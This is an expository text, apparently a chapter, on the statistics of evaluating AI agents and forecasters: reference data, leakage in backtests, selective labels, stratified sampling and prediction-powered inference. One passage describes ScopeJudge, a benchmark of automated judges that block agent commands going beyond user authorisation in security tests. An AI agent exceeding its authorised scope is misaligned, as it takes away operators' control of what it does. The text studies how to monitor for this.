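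In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the reference could also reverse the ranking of older AI models, which give a single forecast instead of probabilities. But *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reports broadly consistent results whether the reference was ERA5 or the operational analysis.

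The ranking of forecasts can also depend on small differences. *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (Chen, Uebbing and colleagues, 2026) compared wind forecasts with readings from 12 stations in an area of mountains and narrow fjords. The root mean squared error was 2.89 metres per second for ECMWF's physics-based forecast, 2.94 for the AI model GraphCast and 2.96 for FourCastNet 3. The comparison is a little unfair to FourCastNet 3, because the researchers used one random forecast from it, and averaging several would normally reduce the error.

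All three models substantially underestimated strong winds. Some of the error probably comes from comparing the average wind over a whole square with the stronger wind at an exposed point. Some may also come from choosing cases by their outcome. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that even an ideal forecast of the average will be too low for events picked because they turned out to be extreme. The provider would make the same mistake if it checked the agent only on lines that turned out to be faulty.

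### Triple collocation

When two references disagree, we can't tell from them alone which is wrong. But with three measurements of the same quantity, we can estimate the size of the random errors in each without knowing the true value. Earth scientists call this method triple collocation.

Suppose we have temperatures for many days and places from a thermometer ($X$), a satellite ($Y$) and an AI forecast ($Z$). Write each as a straight-line function of the true temperature $T$, plus an error:

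$$X = a_x + b_x T + e_x, \qquad Y = a_y + b_y T + e_y, \qquad Z = a_z + b_z T + e_z$$

Here $a$ is a constant offset and $b$ is the scale. A forecast with $b_z = 0.8$ rises by only 0.8°C when the true temperature rises by 1°C. We assume the errors are unrelated to the true temperature and to each other.

Start with the covariance of each pair. The offsets drop out because they don't vary, and the errors drop out because they are unrelated to everything else. Only the part due to the true temperature remains:

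$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y) = b_x b_y \mathrm{Var}(T), \quad \mathrm{Cov}(X,Z) = b_x b_z \mathrm{Var}(T), \quad \mathrm{Cov}(Y,Z) = b_y b_z \mathrm{Var}(T)$$

Next, multiply the two covariances that involve the thermometer and divide by the third. The other scales cancel, which leaves the part of the thermometer's variance that comes from the true temperature:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)}{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,Z)} = b_x^2\,\mathrm{Var}(T)$$

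Subtracting this from the thermometer's total variance gives its error variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(e_x) = \mathrm{Var}(X) - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)}{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,Z)}$$

The same steps work for the satellite and the forecast. Take these invented figures, with variances on the diagonal and covariances elsewhere:

| | Thermometer | Satellite | AI forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer | 17 | 16 | 12.8 |
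| Satellite | 16 | 20 | 12.8 |
| AI forecast | 12.8 | 12.8 | 12.24 |

The thermometer's error variance is $17 - 16 \times 12.8/12.8 = 1$, and the satellite's is $20 - 16 = 4$. The forecast's total variance is 12.24, of which $12.8 \times 12.8/16 = 10.24$ is due to the true temperature and the remaining 2 is error. The square root of $10.24/12.24$ is the forecast's correlation with the true temperature, 0.91. Its correlations with the thermometer and the satellite are lower, 0.89 and 0.82, because both instruments have errors of their own.

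The result depends heavily on the assumption that the errors are unrelated. Suppose we replace the satellite with a reanalysis that has the same error variance but that the AI model was trained on. If the forecast and reanalysis errors have a covariance of 1.5, the covariance between forecast and reanalysis is 14.3, up from 12.8 with the satellite. The formula then gives the forecast an error variance of 0.8 instead of 2, and the thermometer 2.68 instead of 1. The forecast would look more accurate than the thermometer only because it shares some of the reanalysis's errors.

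The assumption that station and reanalysis errors are unrelated also fails when the station readings feed into the reanalysis. *DANRA* (2025) describes a Danish reanalysis that takes in station temperatures but does not directly take in surface winds, so the assumption is more plausible for wind than for temperature.

The method misses some problems even when the errors are unrelated. A thermometer that always reads 2°C too high has an error variance of zero, because the first step removes any constant offset. The method also treats whatever the three measurements have in common as the truth. If the satellite and the forecast both give averages over a square, the method counts the difference between the square's average and the temperature at the station as thermometer error. The method also doesn't directly suit yes/no readings, because their errors depend on the truth. For example, a device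 can misread a faulty line only as sound, and vice versa.

### Testing on past cases in time order

Records let the provider check the agent on thousands of old complaints at once, which is called backtesting. The provider should build the agent on earlier complaints and test it on later ones. Suppose a storm damages a cable in March and forty households on one street complain. If the provider splits its complaints at random, some of those forty will be used to build the agent and others to test it. The agent can then do well because it learned that the street had a fault in March, which would not help it in April.

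A single split tests only one period. The provider can instead build on January to June and test on July, then build on January to July and test on August, and so on. *The New Quant* (2025), a survey of language models in finance, recommends such rolling tests, with a gap between the building and test periods. If repair records take three weeks to close, the provider wouldn't have known on 1 July how late June's complaints turned out, so the agent shouldn't learn from those outcomes.

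In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) used a log of 251,734 purchases by a multinational company to build and test a simple simulated agent. The log shows each purchase as a series of steps, such as creating an order, recording delivery and clearing the invoice. They built the agent on the first 80% of purchases to finish and tested it on the last 20%.

The agent is a table of counts, not a language model. It classifies a purchase's situation by features such as the last step, the type of item and the amount of money, then picks the step that most often came next in similar past situations. If that step followed in 70% of them, its predicted chance of being right is 70%. The agent hands the decision to a person if the table has fewer than 50 cases of the situation, if the typical sums of money are too large, or if past cases are spread over too many next steps. The researchers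 measured that spread by entropy, which is 2 bits for four equally common steps.

With a limit of 2 bits, the agent predicted that it would get 67.5% of its decisions right, and it got 63.7%. The average gap over a range of limits was 3.4 percentage points, and the largest was 4.0. The gaps are fairly small, but the agent did worse than predicted in every example that Pal and Bhattacharya tabulate. This may be because the company's process changed over time. Sorting purchases by when they finished also puts slow ones in the test set, and those may be harder to predict. Because the figures are averages, larger errors in different situations could have cancelled out.

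For whole purchases, the prediction was wrong in the other direction. The researchers multiplied the chances of getting through each step, counting steps left to a person as safe. They predicted that 40.4% of purchases would finish without a mistake, but 49.6% did. Multiplying assumes that success at each step is independent of the others, but routine purchases tended to go right at every step.

"Right" here means that the agent chose the step the staff had taken. The log can't show whether another step would have worked equally well, or whether the staff made a mistake.

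### When the answer leaks

An old complaint already has an outcome, which the agent may be able to look up. If it can search the provider's ticket system, it may find a note that a technician replaced the cable two days after the complaint. The outcome may also be in a language model's training data, and the choice of questions can reveal it.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) show in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* how a test question can give away its own answer. Suppose a researcher running a test in 2025 uses a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows that the answer is available in 2025 can conclude that it is "no". They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, had this kind of flaw. They recommend using only questions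 for which every possible answer could already have been confirmed.

Search is a larger problem. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took about 390 old forecasting questions and used search engines' date filters to look for pages from before each question opened. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. For a question about North Korean missile tests, the filter let through a database first published in 2017 that its owners had kept updating. Another page showed current news beside an old article.

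The researchers then had a language model forecast 93 of these questions. Its average Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that leaked strong evidence or the answer. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, so nearly all of the model's apparent skill came from the leaks. The researchers chose only questions where a page revealed the answer, so the effect over all questions would be smaller. They also used the same model to identify leaks and to make the forecasts, although its leak ratings matched human ones fairly well.

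Turning off search doesn't remove what a model learned in training. Telling it to ignore events after a given day isn't reliable either, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because language models can't consistently identify which of their knowledge dates from after that day. Using events from after the model's training cutoff is safer, but Paleka and colleagues warn that stated cutoffs can be wrong by a few months and that only the release date is a firm limit.

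A small leak can have a large effect on the Brier score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leak as pulling the honest forecast part of the way towards the outcome. If $w$ is the share of the distance covered and $b_0$ is the honest squared error, the remaining error is $(1-w)^2 b_0$, so the leak removes

$$b_0 - (1-w)^2 b_0 = b_0\,w(2-w)$$

Suppose a forecaster who hasn't seen the outcome gives a probability of 0.4 to an event that then happens. The squared error is 0.36. If leaked information about the outcome moves the forecast halfway to 1, to 0.7, the squared error falls by three-quarters, to 0.09.

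Zhang and Stadie tested this by deliberately leaking outcomes into training data. They trained two copies of a model on text that included news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The text was identical except that one copy's documents omitted the outcomes. With 64 documents per question, the copy that had seen the outcomes had a Brier score 0.063 lower than the other. For questions without such documents, the two copies scored about the same.

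People often look for leaks by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this comparison can't establish a leak. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions, by 0.044 to 0.061 on the Brier scale. A model's legitimate knowledge goes out of date as events get further from its cutoff, which can lower its scores without any leak.

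### Questions about the future

No training text or web page can contain the outcome of an event that hasn't happened. If the agent forecasts which customers will cancel next quarter, and the provider stores the forecasts with their dates, the outcomes can't leak into them. ForecastBench and FutureX, two live benchmarks for language models, work this way.

The stored forecasts also help detect leaks in other tests. A model's legitimate knowledge should fade gradually across its training cutoff, while memorised outcomes should stop abruptly there. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's answers to past questions with forecasts that two older OpenAI models had made in real time for ForecastBench. GPT-5.5's advantage dropped by 0.078 on the Brier scale at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124).

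That is good evidence of some leakage, but it is based on 60 questions on one side of the cutoff and 339 on the other. When the researchers compared GPT-5.5 with models from other companies, the drop was 0.034 and could have been chance. The same comparison showed no significant drop for three other leading models, though it could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11.

A model can still copy other people's forecasts when the questions are about the future. Paleka and colleagues point out that many benchmark questions come from sites where people publish their own forecasts. A model that finds those forecasts can match the human crowd without any forecasting skill. The provider has the same problem if its agent can read a technician's guess in the ticket.

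The main drawback is delay. Paleka and colleagues note that such a test can take months or years, which is too slow for comparing each new model. To check forecasts of who will cancel within a year, the provider must wait a year, and by then it may have replaced the agent. A later section covers how this delay affects alarms.

Scoring only the forecasts that settle first gives a biased result. Suppose the agent gives each of 100 customers a 0.3 probability of cancelling within a year. After three months, ten have cancelled, and the other 90 still could. The settled cases are all cancellations, so if the provider scores only those, 0.3 looks far too low. To avoid this, the provider has to wait until the outcome is known for all 100 customers, or ask about a shorter period, which is a different question.

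### Outcomes that nobody observed

A bank learns whether people repay a loan only if it lends to them, and a court learns whether defendants commit a crime while awaiting trial only if a judge releases them. Earlier decisions therefore determine which cases have an outcome on record, which researchers call the **selective labels** problem.

Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 loan applicants a 20% probability of default. After interviewing them, the bank lends to 600, and 60 of those default. The recorded default rate is only 10%, but the model's estimate could still be right, because the loan officers may have noticed things in the interviews that weren't in the model's data. If 140 of the 400 people they turned away would have defaulted, the true rate among all 1,000 applicants is 20%.

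The records alone can't rule this out. The default rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the 400 would have defaulted, to 46%, if all of them would have. More loans of the same kind won't narrow this range. The bank could lend to a small random share of the people it would normally refuse, and use their results to estimate the rest. A court can't release dangerous defendants at random, but if it assigns cases to judges randomly, researchers can compare lenient judges with strict ones. The lenient judges' records show what happened to some of the people strict judges would have kept in jail.

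The provider has the same problem if it sends technicians only when the agent's probability is above 0.25. It will have no test results for the other lines, and it will discover a fault the agent missed only if the customer complains again. Testing a few of those lines at random would cost much less than the bank's experiment.

### Codes that differ from what happened

A record contains what someone entered, which may differ from what happened. A technician who finds nobody at home may close the job as "no fault found" because the form has no better option. If technicians often do this on faulty lines, the records will make a calibrated agent look overconfident, just as the clerks' mistaken labels did.

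Recorded dates can be misleading too. If goods arrive on Monday but a clerk enters the delivery on Thursday, after the invoice, an agent that predicted the real order of events will be marked wrong. The provider can look for such problems by checking a random sample of closed jobs with a phone call or a second visit.

People also revise records. Paleka and colleagues cite the energy company Enron, which drastically changed its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002. Many financial databases no longer show the original figures. If a forecaster uses such a database to predict Enron's share price in 2000, it has information that no investor had at the time. To avoid this, the provider should keep dated copies of its records instead of relying on the current version.

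### Outputs that change the outcome

The agent's outputs affect what the provider does, whereas a weather forecast doesn't affect the weather. Suppose the agent gives 100 working lines a 0.8 probability of failing within a month, and the provider replaces all the cables. If five lines then fail, the agent seems badly overconfident, although 80 might have failed without the repairs.

The effect can also make a bad forecast look good. If a bank charges people more interest because a model gives them a high probability of default, the higher payments may cause some of them to default. The model's high probabilities then match the records better than they would have if the bank had charged the normal rate.

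To check whether a line is faulty now, the provider can avoid the problem by testing the line before repairing it. For a forecast of future failures, it could choose 50 of the 100 lines at random and leave them alone. If about 40 of these fail, the agent's 0.8 was about right for the whole group, and comparing them with the repaired lines shows how many failures the repairs prevented. But around 40 customers would lose their connection after the agent had predicted it. A provider might accept that once, with a smaller group and quick repairs. A hospital that predicts which patients will deteriorate can't withhold treatment to see whether the prediction was right.

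## Which cases to check and how to estimate from them

Once the provider has a reference source, it must decide which cases to check. Suppose it wants to know how many of the month's 10,000 complaints the agent sends to the wrong department, and an experienced clerk has time to check a few hundred of the agent's choices. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the clerk is always right. If she isn't, the provider can apply the correction for imperfect labels described earlier.

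### Simple random samples

The simplest method is to give every complaint the same chance of entering the sample. If the agent gets a share $p$ of its choices wrong and the clerk checks $n$ of them, the error rate in the sample has a standard error of

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and about 95% of samples give a rate within 1.96 standard errors of $p$. The product $p(1-p)$ is largest when $p$ is 0.5, so a provider that knows nothing about the error rate can plan for that case. To be within 5 percentage points, it needs $1.96\sqrt{0.25/n} = 0.05$, which gives $n = 384.2$, or 385 complaints.

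The total number of complaints hardly affects how many the provider needs to check. Sampling $n$ out of $M$ complaints without repeats multiplies the standard error by about $\sqrt{1-n/M}$, which lowers the number of checks needed from 385 to 370 when there are 10,000 complaints and leaves it at 385 when there are a million. The precision the provider wants matters much more. A margin of 5 points is useless if the true error rate is about 5%, and narrowing it to 1 point at that rate takes about 1,825 checks.

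The formula fails if the clerk finds no errors, because it then gives a standard error of zero. The chance of finding no errors in $n$ checks is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. This is the **rule of three**: after $n$ checks without an error, the provider can be 95% confident that the true rate is below $3/n$. For 200 clean checks that is 1.5%, so as many as 150 of the 10,000 complaints could still be misdirected. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the clerk would have to check 3,000 complaints and find no errors.

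### Checking some groups more heavily

Suppose the agent reports high confidence in 9,000 of its choices and gets 2% of them wrong, and reports low confidence in the other 1,000 and gets 30% wrong. That makes 180 errors in the first group and 300 in the second, or 4.8% overall. An error rate estimated from a simple random sample of 400 choices has a standard error of 1.07 percentage points. Such a sample contains 40 low-confidence choices on average, but it could easily contain 30 or 50. A sample with 50 will tend to overstate the agent's error rate.

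**Stratified sampling** removes this source of luck. The provider divides the complaints into groups, called strata, and decides in advance how many to draw at random from each. It then weights each group's error rate by the group's share of all complaints:

$$\hat\theta = \sum_h \frac{M_h}{M}\,\bar y_h, \qquad SE^2 = \sum_h \left(\frac{M_h}{M}\right)^2 \frac{s_h^2}{n_h}$$

Here $M_h$ is the number of complaints in group $h$, $n_h$ is the number checked, $\bar y_h$ is the error rate among those, and $s_h$ is the standard deviation of the answers in the group. For yes/no answers with error rate $p_h$, $s_h$ is $\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$. The second formula leaves out the small adjustment for sampling without repeats.

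The standard error is lowest when $n_h$ is proportional to $M_h s_h$, the group's size times its standard deviation. Large groups need more checks because they count for more, and groups with mixed results need more because a few checks give only an imprecise estimate. In the example, the high-confidence group has a standard deviation of 0.14 and the low-confidence group 0.458. The products are 1,260 and 458, so about 293 of the 400 checks should go to the high-confidence group and 107 to the other.

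| Split of the 400 checks | High confidence | Low confidence | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 360 | about 40 | 1.07 |
| Proportional to size | 360 | 40 | 0.98 |
| Half and half | 200 | 200 | 0.95 |
| Size times standard deviation | 293 | 107 | 0.86 |

A simple random sample would need about 619 checks to match the best split.

All these figures assume that the provider weights the results. If it drew 200 cases from each group and counted errors without weighting, it would report an error rate of about 16%. Even with the best split, the unweighted rate would be about 9.5%, twice the true rate.

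The weights can also be written case by case, which helps when the provider has many groups or gives every complaint its own chance of selection. If $\pi_i$ is the inclusion probability of complaint $i$, each checked complaint stands for $1/\pi_i$ complaints:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i\ \text{checked}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the agent chose wrongly and 0 otherwise. A checked complaint in the high-confidence group stands for 9,000/293, or 30.7, complaints, and one in the low-confidence group for 1,000/107, or 9.3. If the clerk finds 6 errors in the first group and 32 in the second, the estimate is $6 \times 30.7 + 32 \times 9.3$, or about 483 errors, which is 4.8%. The same formula works for other quantities. With each complaint's squared error as $y_i$, it estimates the Brier score for all 10,000.

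Weighting cannot correct for cases whose inclusion probability was zero. If the clerk checks only low-confidence choices, the provider will measure a 30% error rate for those choices and learn nothing about the other 9,000, just as the bank in the previous section learned nothing about the applicants it turned away. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing automated judges of AI agents, has this limitation. Annotators reviewed only agent runs in which a judge had flagged at least one error, because reviewing the others would have meant evaluating them from scratch. Their answers show how often a flag was justified, but not how many errors the judges missed in the unflagged runs.

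### Using a model's confidence to form the groups

The agent's confidence doesn't have to be calibrated for stratifying to work, because it only decides which group a complaint belongs to. The error rates come from the clerk's answers. But stratifying only helps if the error rates differ between groups.

Choi and colleagues tested such a design on GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, where they knew its true accuracy was 80.54%. They grouped the answers by stated confidence, drew a small sample to check against the correct answers, and repeated the draw 5,000 times. With 200 checks, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.46 points when they split the checks in proportion to group size, and 2.41 points with the best possible split, which they could calculate only because they knew all the correct answers.

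Checking the same number in every group gave a much larger error of 4.56 points. A simple random sample of 200 would have an error of about 2.8 points by the formula above, so the equal split was worse than ignoring confidence. GPT-5.5 had put most of its answers into a few confidence groups, and the equal split used most of the checks on groups that barely affected the total. A half-and-half split did fairly well in the two-group example because the smaller group had far more varied results.

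### How ScopeJudge drew its sample

In *ScopeJudge*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) chose not to fill their sample with errors, as researchers may be tempted to do when errors are rare. They were building a benchmark for automated judges that inspect each of an AI agent's commands and block any that goes out of bounds. They had thousands of runs in which agents attempted security tests that tempted them to go beyond what the user had authorised. The researchers selected only 100 of these runs because five professional security testers had to label every command.

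They stratified the 100 runs by task and by the model behind the agent, so that every model family was included. They kept violations at their natural rate, 7.7% of commands. The runs contained 4,897 commands and roughly 380 violations, which they considered enough to measure the share of violations that a judge catches.

They didn't add more violations because that would distort a judge's precision, the share of its alarms that are justified. Suppose a judge catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 7% of harmless commands. At the natural rate of violations, 49% of its alarms are justified. In a set where half the commands are violations, 92% of its alarms would be justified, and someone might deploy the judge without expecting about half its alarms to be false.

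Weighting could have corrected this if everyone who used the benchmark applied the weights. The researchers would also have needed some way to find likely violations before the experts labelled them. Keeping the natural rate seems safer for a benchmark that other people will use to calculate plain percentages. Oversampling risky cases and weighting the results is usually more efficient for the provider, which does its own calculations.

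The 4,897 commands carry less information than 4,897 separately drawn ones, because commands from the same run resemble each other. If each run has $m$ commands and the correlation between results in the same run is $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of about $1+(m-1)\rho$. With 49 commands per run and a modest $\rho$ of 0.05, that factor is 3.4, so the sample is about as informative as 1,440 independent commands. The provider's sample would lose information in the same way if it drew whole streets instead of single complaints.

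### Correcting a cheap score with checked cases

The provider could also use an automated judge to estimate, for every complaint, the probability that the agent chose the wrong department. Averaging these probabilities over 10,000 complaints would remove nearly all the sampling error. But if the judge tends to overestimate them, the average will be too high no matter how many complaints it covers.

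**Prediction-powered inference**, which statisticians introduced in 2023, combines the judge's scores with the clerk's checks. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, write the basic estimator as

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j\ \text{unchecked}} f_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{checked}} (y_i - f_i)$$

where $f$ is the judge's score, $y$ is the clerk's answer, $N$ is the number of unchecked complaints and $n$ is the number of checked ones. The first term is the average score. The second is the average amount by which the score falls short of the truth, measured on a random sample.

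Suppose the judge's scores average 7% over 9,800 unchecked complaints and 8% over the 200 checked ones. The clerk finds that 6% of the checked complaints are wrong, so the judge's scores are 2 points too high on average, and the estimate is $7 - 2 = 5$%. We can also get 5% by lowering the clerk's 6% by 1 point, because the checked complaints scored 1 point higher than the rest. That difference suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly too many difficult complaints.

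A weak score makes this adjustment unreliable, so a later version of the method multiplies it by a number $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar y + \lambda\,(\bar f_{\text{unchecked}} - \bar f_{\text{checked}})$$

With $\lambda = 0$ the provider ignores the judge, and with $\lambda = 1$ it gets the basic estimator. In the example, $\lambda = 0.5$ gives 5.5%. To find the best value, let $s^2$ be the variance of the clerk's answers over all cases, $s_f^2$ the variance of the scores, and $r$ the correlation between the two. The variance of the estimate is

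$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_\lambda) = \frac{s^2}{n} + \lambda^2 s_f^2\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{N}\right) - \frac{2\lambda\, r s s_f}{n}$$

which is lowest at $\lambda = r s / \big(s_f(1+n/N)\big)$. Substituting this value gives

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{s^2}{n}\left(1 - r^2\,\frac{N}{N+n}\right)$$

The factor $s^2/n$ is the variance of an estimate from the clerk's checks alone, and the bracket is the factor by which the scores reduce it. When unchecked cases far outnumber checked ones, $N/(N+n)$ is close to 1, so $n$ checks combined with the scores give about the same precision as $n/(1-r^2)$ checks alone.

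| Correlation of score and reference answer | Checks saved | What 200 checks are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 208 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 220 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 267 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 556 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 1,053 |

With 9,800 unchecked complaints, the figure for $r = 0.8$ is slightly lower, at 536.

In this method, a stronger correlation improves only the estimate's precision. Choosing the checked cases at random protects against bias. If the judge added 10 points to every score, both averages in the adjustment would rise by 10 points and the estimate wouldn't change. Even a judge whose scores fell as the risk of an error rose would help, because $\lambda$ would become negative. But if the clerk checked only low-confidence choices, the provider would measure the judge's error on those and wrongly apply it to all the others, however strong the correlation.

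### Why an accurate judge may save little

Because the saving depends on the square of $r$, weakly correlated scores help very little. A judge can be right nearly all the time and still correlate only modestly with the truth. Chen and colleagues show how to calculate $r$ for yes/no judgements from the agent's error rate and the rates of the judge's two kinds of mistake. For example, a judge might catch 80% of the agent's errors and wrongly flag 5% of its right choices. If the agent is wrong 4.8% of the time, the judge is right about 94% of the complaints, but its correlation with the truth is only 0.57, which saves about a third of the checks. If the agent were wrong half the time, the same judge would have a correlation of 0.76 and save 58%.

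The formula also assumes that the provider knows the best $\lambda$, but the provider has to estimate $\lambda$ from the same few hundred checks, which adds some error. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026) cites earlier work that found the gains were often small or negligible in practice.

One reason they suggest is that a score can be useful for some cases and misleading for others. In their example, the score is high when the true value is far from average in either direction. Over all cases, the correlation between the score and the true value is zero, so the best $\lambda$ is zero and the scores don't help. But among the cases above average, the score rises with the true value, and using the scores only for those cases reduces the variance by up to 16%. The example is artificial, since anyone who knew which cases were above average would have better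 information than the score. But the idea is still useful when, for example, the judge is good on English complaints and poor on Polish ones. The provider could then use its scores only for the English ones.

How the provider uses the judge also matters. As described earlier, it can estimate the judge's two error rates and use them to correct the judge's overall count. Choi and colleagues compared this with having people check a random sample directly. They had eight models judge each other's answers, giving 56 pairs of judge and judged model. For each pair, they calculated how many human labels each method needed to reach the same precision. Correcting the judge's count took fewer labels in only 6 of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro, and in none on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images.

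The judges' overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether using them would save human labels. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it took four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. Showing that a judge can spot wrong answers is hard when the judged model gives few of them. Even this calculation understates the work of using a judge, because it leaves out finding enough wrong answers to test the judge on.

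Prediction-powered inference uses the human labels differently, so this result doesn't count against it. For the judge that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of right choices, the formula in Choi and colleagues implies that correcting the judge's count takes twice as many labels as checking directly. Prediction-powered inference takes a third fewer than checking directly. It starts from the clerk's own estimate of the error rate and adjusts it, whereas the correction method uses her labels only to measure how often the judge is wrong.

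### How many labels the method saves in practice

Researchers usually report the saving as an effective sample size. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) defines this as the number of labelled cases that an ordinary estimate would need for an equally narrow confidence interval. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) notes that its version requires the true labels of all cases. Researchers have those labels when they test a method on a dataset that is already fully labelled, but the provider has to estimate its saving from the cases it has checked.

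In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested the method on six datasets from an annual machine translation competition, estimating which of two translation systems people preferred and by how much. In each of 1,000 trials, they used human scores for 20 to 200 source texts and only automatic scores for another 800. They compared the estimates with the difference in human scores over the whole dataset.

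Confidence intervals based only on GEMBA, an automatic score produced by a language model, were very narrow and contained the true difference only about 30% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. When the researchers corrected these scores with human scores, the intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human scores alone. MetricX, a score from a trained model, narrowed the intervals considerably more than BLEU, an older measure based on matching words.

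Gao and colleagues also propose a simple measure of the saving. For each pair of systems, they calculate the difference in human scores and the difference in automatic scores on every text. They square the correlation between these two sets of differences, then average the squares over all pairs. A value of 0.4 means people need to score about 40% fewer texts.

Using differences matters because an automatic score can correlate well with human scores just by being lower for texts that are hard to translate, which doesn't help anyone choose between two systems that translated the same texts. To compare its agent with a possible replacement, the provider should measure how well the judge's scores track the difference between the two, and have the clerk check both agents on the same complaints. Using different texts for the two systems increased the average variance in all six datasets, by 11%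 to 167% with prediction-powered estimates and by 16% to 181% with human scores alone.

The method is less reliable with few labels. In simulations with occasional extreme values, the standard test produced too many false positives when the labelled sample was small. Gao and colleagues offer a safer alternative, a permutation test that compares the result with those obtained by randomly changing signs.

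A provider may have several cheap scores at different prices. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for dividing a fixed budget between them. In one possible arrangement, a cascade, a small model scores every complaint, a larger one scores some of them to correct the small model's average, and the clerk checks a few to correct the larger model's. In the paper's experiments, the method relied mainly on cheap scorers when the budget was small and added expensive ones as it grew. To divide the budget, the provider has to know how the scores correlate with each other and with the truth, which it can estimate from a small first sample or from older data.

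### Better sampling or later correction?

The provider can use the judge's scores to choose which complaints to check or to adjust the estimate afterwards, but these two uses often remove the same error. In the example with two groups, if the score is 1 for low-confidence choices and 0 for the rest, its correlation with the agent's errors is 0.39. Correcting a simple random sample of 400 with this score lowers the standard error from 1.07 to about 0.98 points, the same as stratified sampling in proportion to size. Both methods deal with the chance that the sample contains too many or too few low-confidence choices, so the correction changes nothing if the provider has already drawn exactly 10% of the sample from that group.

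Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured how much this overlap matters. They used three datasets in which people had compared pairs of model responses, and a fourth in which people had judged whether 19 question-answering systems supported their answers with evidence. They hid the human labels, then compared ways of choosing a quarter of them to reveal and ways of using the revealed labels. Their reference method sorts the cases into ten groups by automatic score, samples from each group in proportion to its size, and averages the human labels with the right weights.

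Stratifying by score gave most of the benefit. Without it, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% larger on the preference datasets and up to three times as large for the question-answering systems. When the researchers shuffled the scores to make them uninformative, the gain disappeared.

Adding a correction after stratification helped very little. The best possible linear correction, which requires all the human labels, reduced the mean squared error by only another 1.00% to 5.27%. When the researchers fitted a separate correction in each group from the labels they had revealed, the error on the preference datasets rose by 3% to 9%. The same kind of correction had reduced it by 5% to 38% when they hadn't stratified by score first.

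This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, who started from simple random samples. If the clerk has already checked a random sample, the provider can still gain from a correction. If the provider is planning a new sample and already has the scores, it can get most of the same benefit by stratifying, without estimating $\lambda$. The groups shouldn't be too small, though. On one dataset, with 100 labels and 40 groups, 30 of the groups received only two labels each, and halving the number of groups gave better estimates.

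### When confidence sends the checks to the wrong place

Liu and colleagues also tried to improve on proportional sampling by giving more checks to groups where the scores implied more varied results. This reduced the mean squared error for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems. The change in error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase.

For the system with the largest reduction, people had given the same verdict on every answer in the five lowest-scoring groups, so checking many of those answers was a waste. For the system with the largest increase, the automatic scores in the top group were almost 1, which implied that nearly all its answers were good, but people accepted only 77% of them. The rule cut the checks in that group from 25 to 5, even though the automatic scores were most misleading there. Making the scores more extreme increased the error in 26 of 27 comparisons,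 while making them less extreme reduced it in 20.

The provider could make the same mistake with its 400 checks. If it believed the agent's claim that only 0.1% of its high-confidence choices were wrong, it would use the formula and check 153 of those choices and 247 of the others. Because the true error rates are 2% and 30%, the standard error would be 1.06 points, hardly better than that of a simple random sample. The weighted estimate would still be unbiased, because the weights come from the sizes of the groups and not from the agent's claims.

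A small first round of checks, or pilot, could reveal where the errors are, but the provider then has to be careful about how it combines the pilot with the second round. If the pilot happens to find no errors in a group that contains some, the provider will send few further checks there, and the pilot's low error rate will dominate that group's average. If the pilot happens to find too many errors, the provider will send more checks there, which will dilute the pilot's high error rate. The estimated error rate will therefore be too low on average.

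When Liu and colleagues used a pilot to set the final split and pooled all the labels, their 95% confidence intervals contained the truth in only 75% to 91% of samples, depending on the system. A split halfway between the pilot-based and score-based splits gave a lower mean squared error than the score-based split for 17 of the 19 systems. But its 95% confidence intervals contained the truth in only 88% to 94% of samples, and it helped in only one of eight comparisons on the preference datasets.

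More elaborate methods choose individual cases instead of setting how many to check in each group. One of them beat a version of itself that chose cases at random for 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat simple stratified sampling for only four. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend starting with proportional sampling within score groups and adding anything else only if it improves the results.

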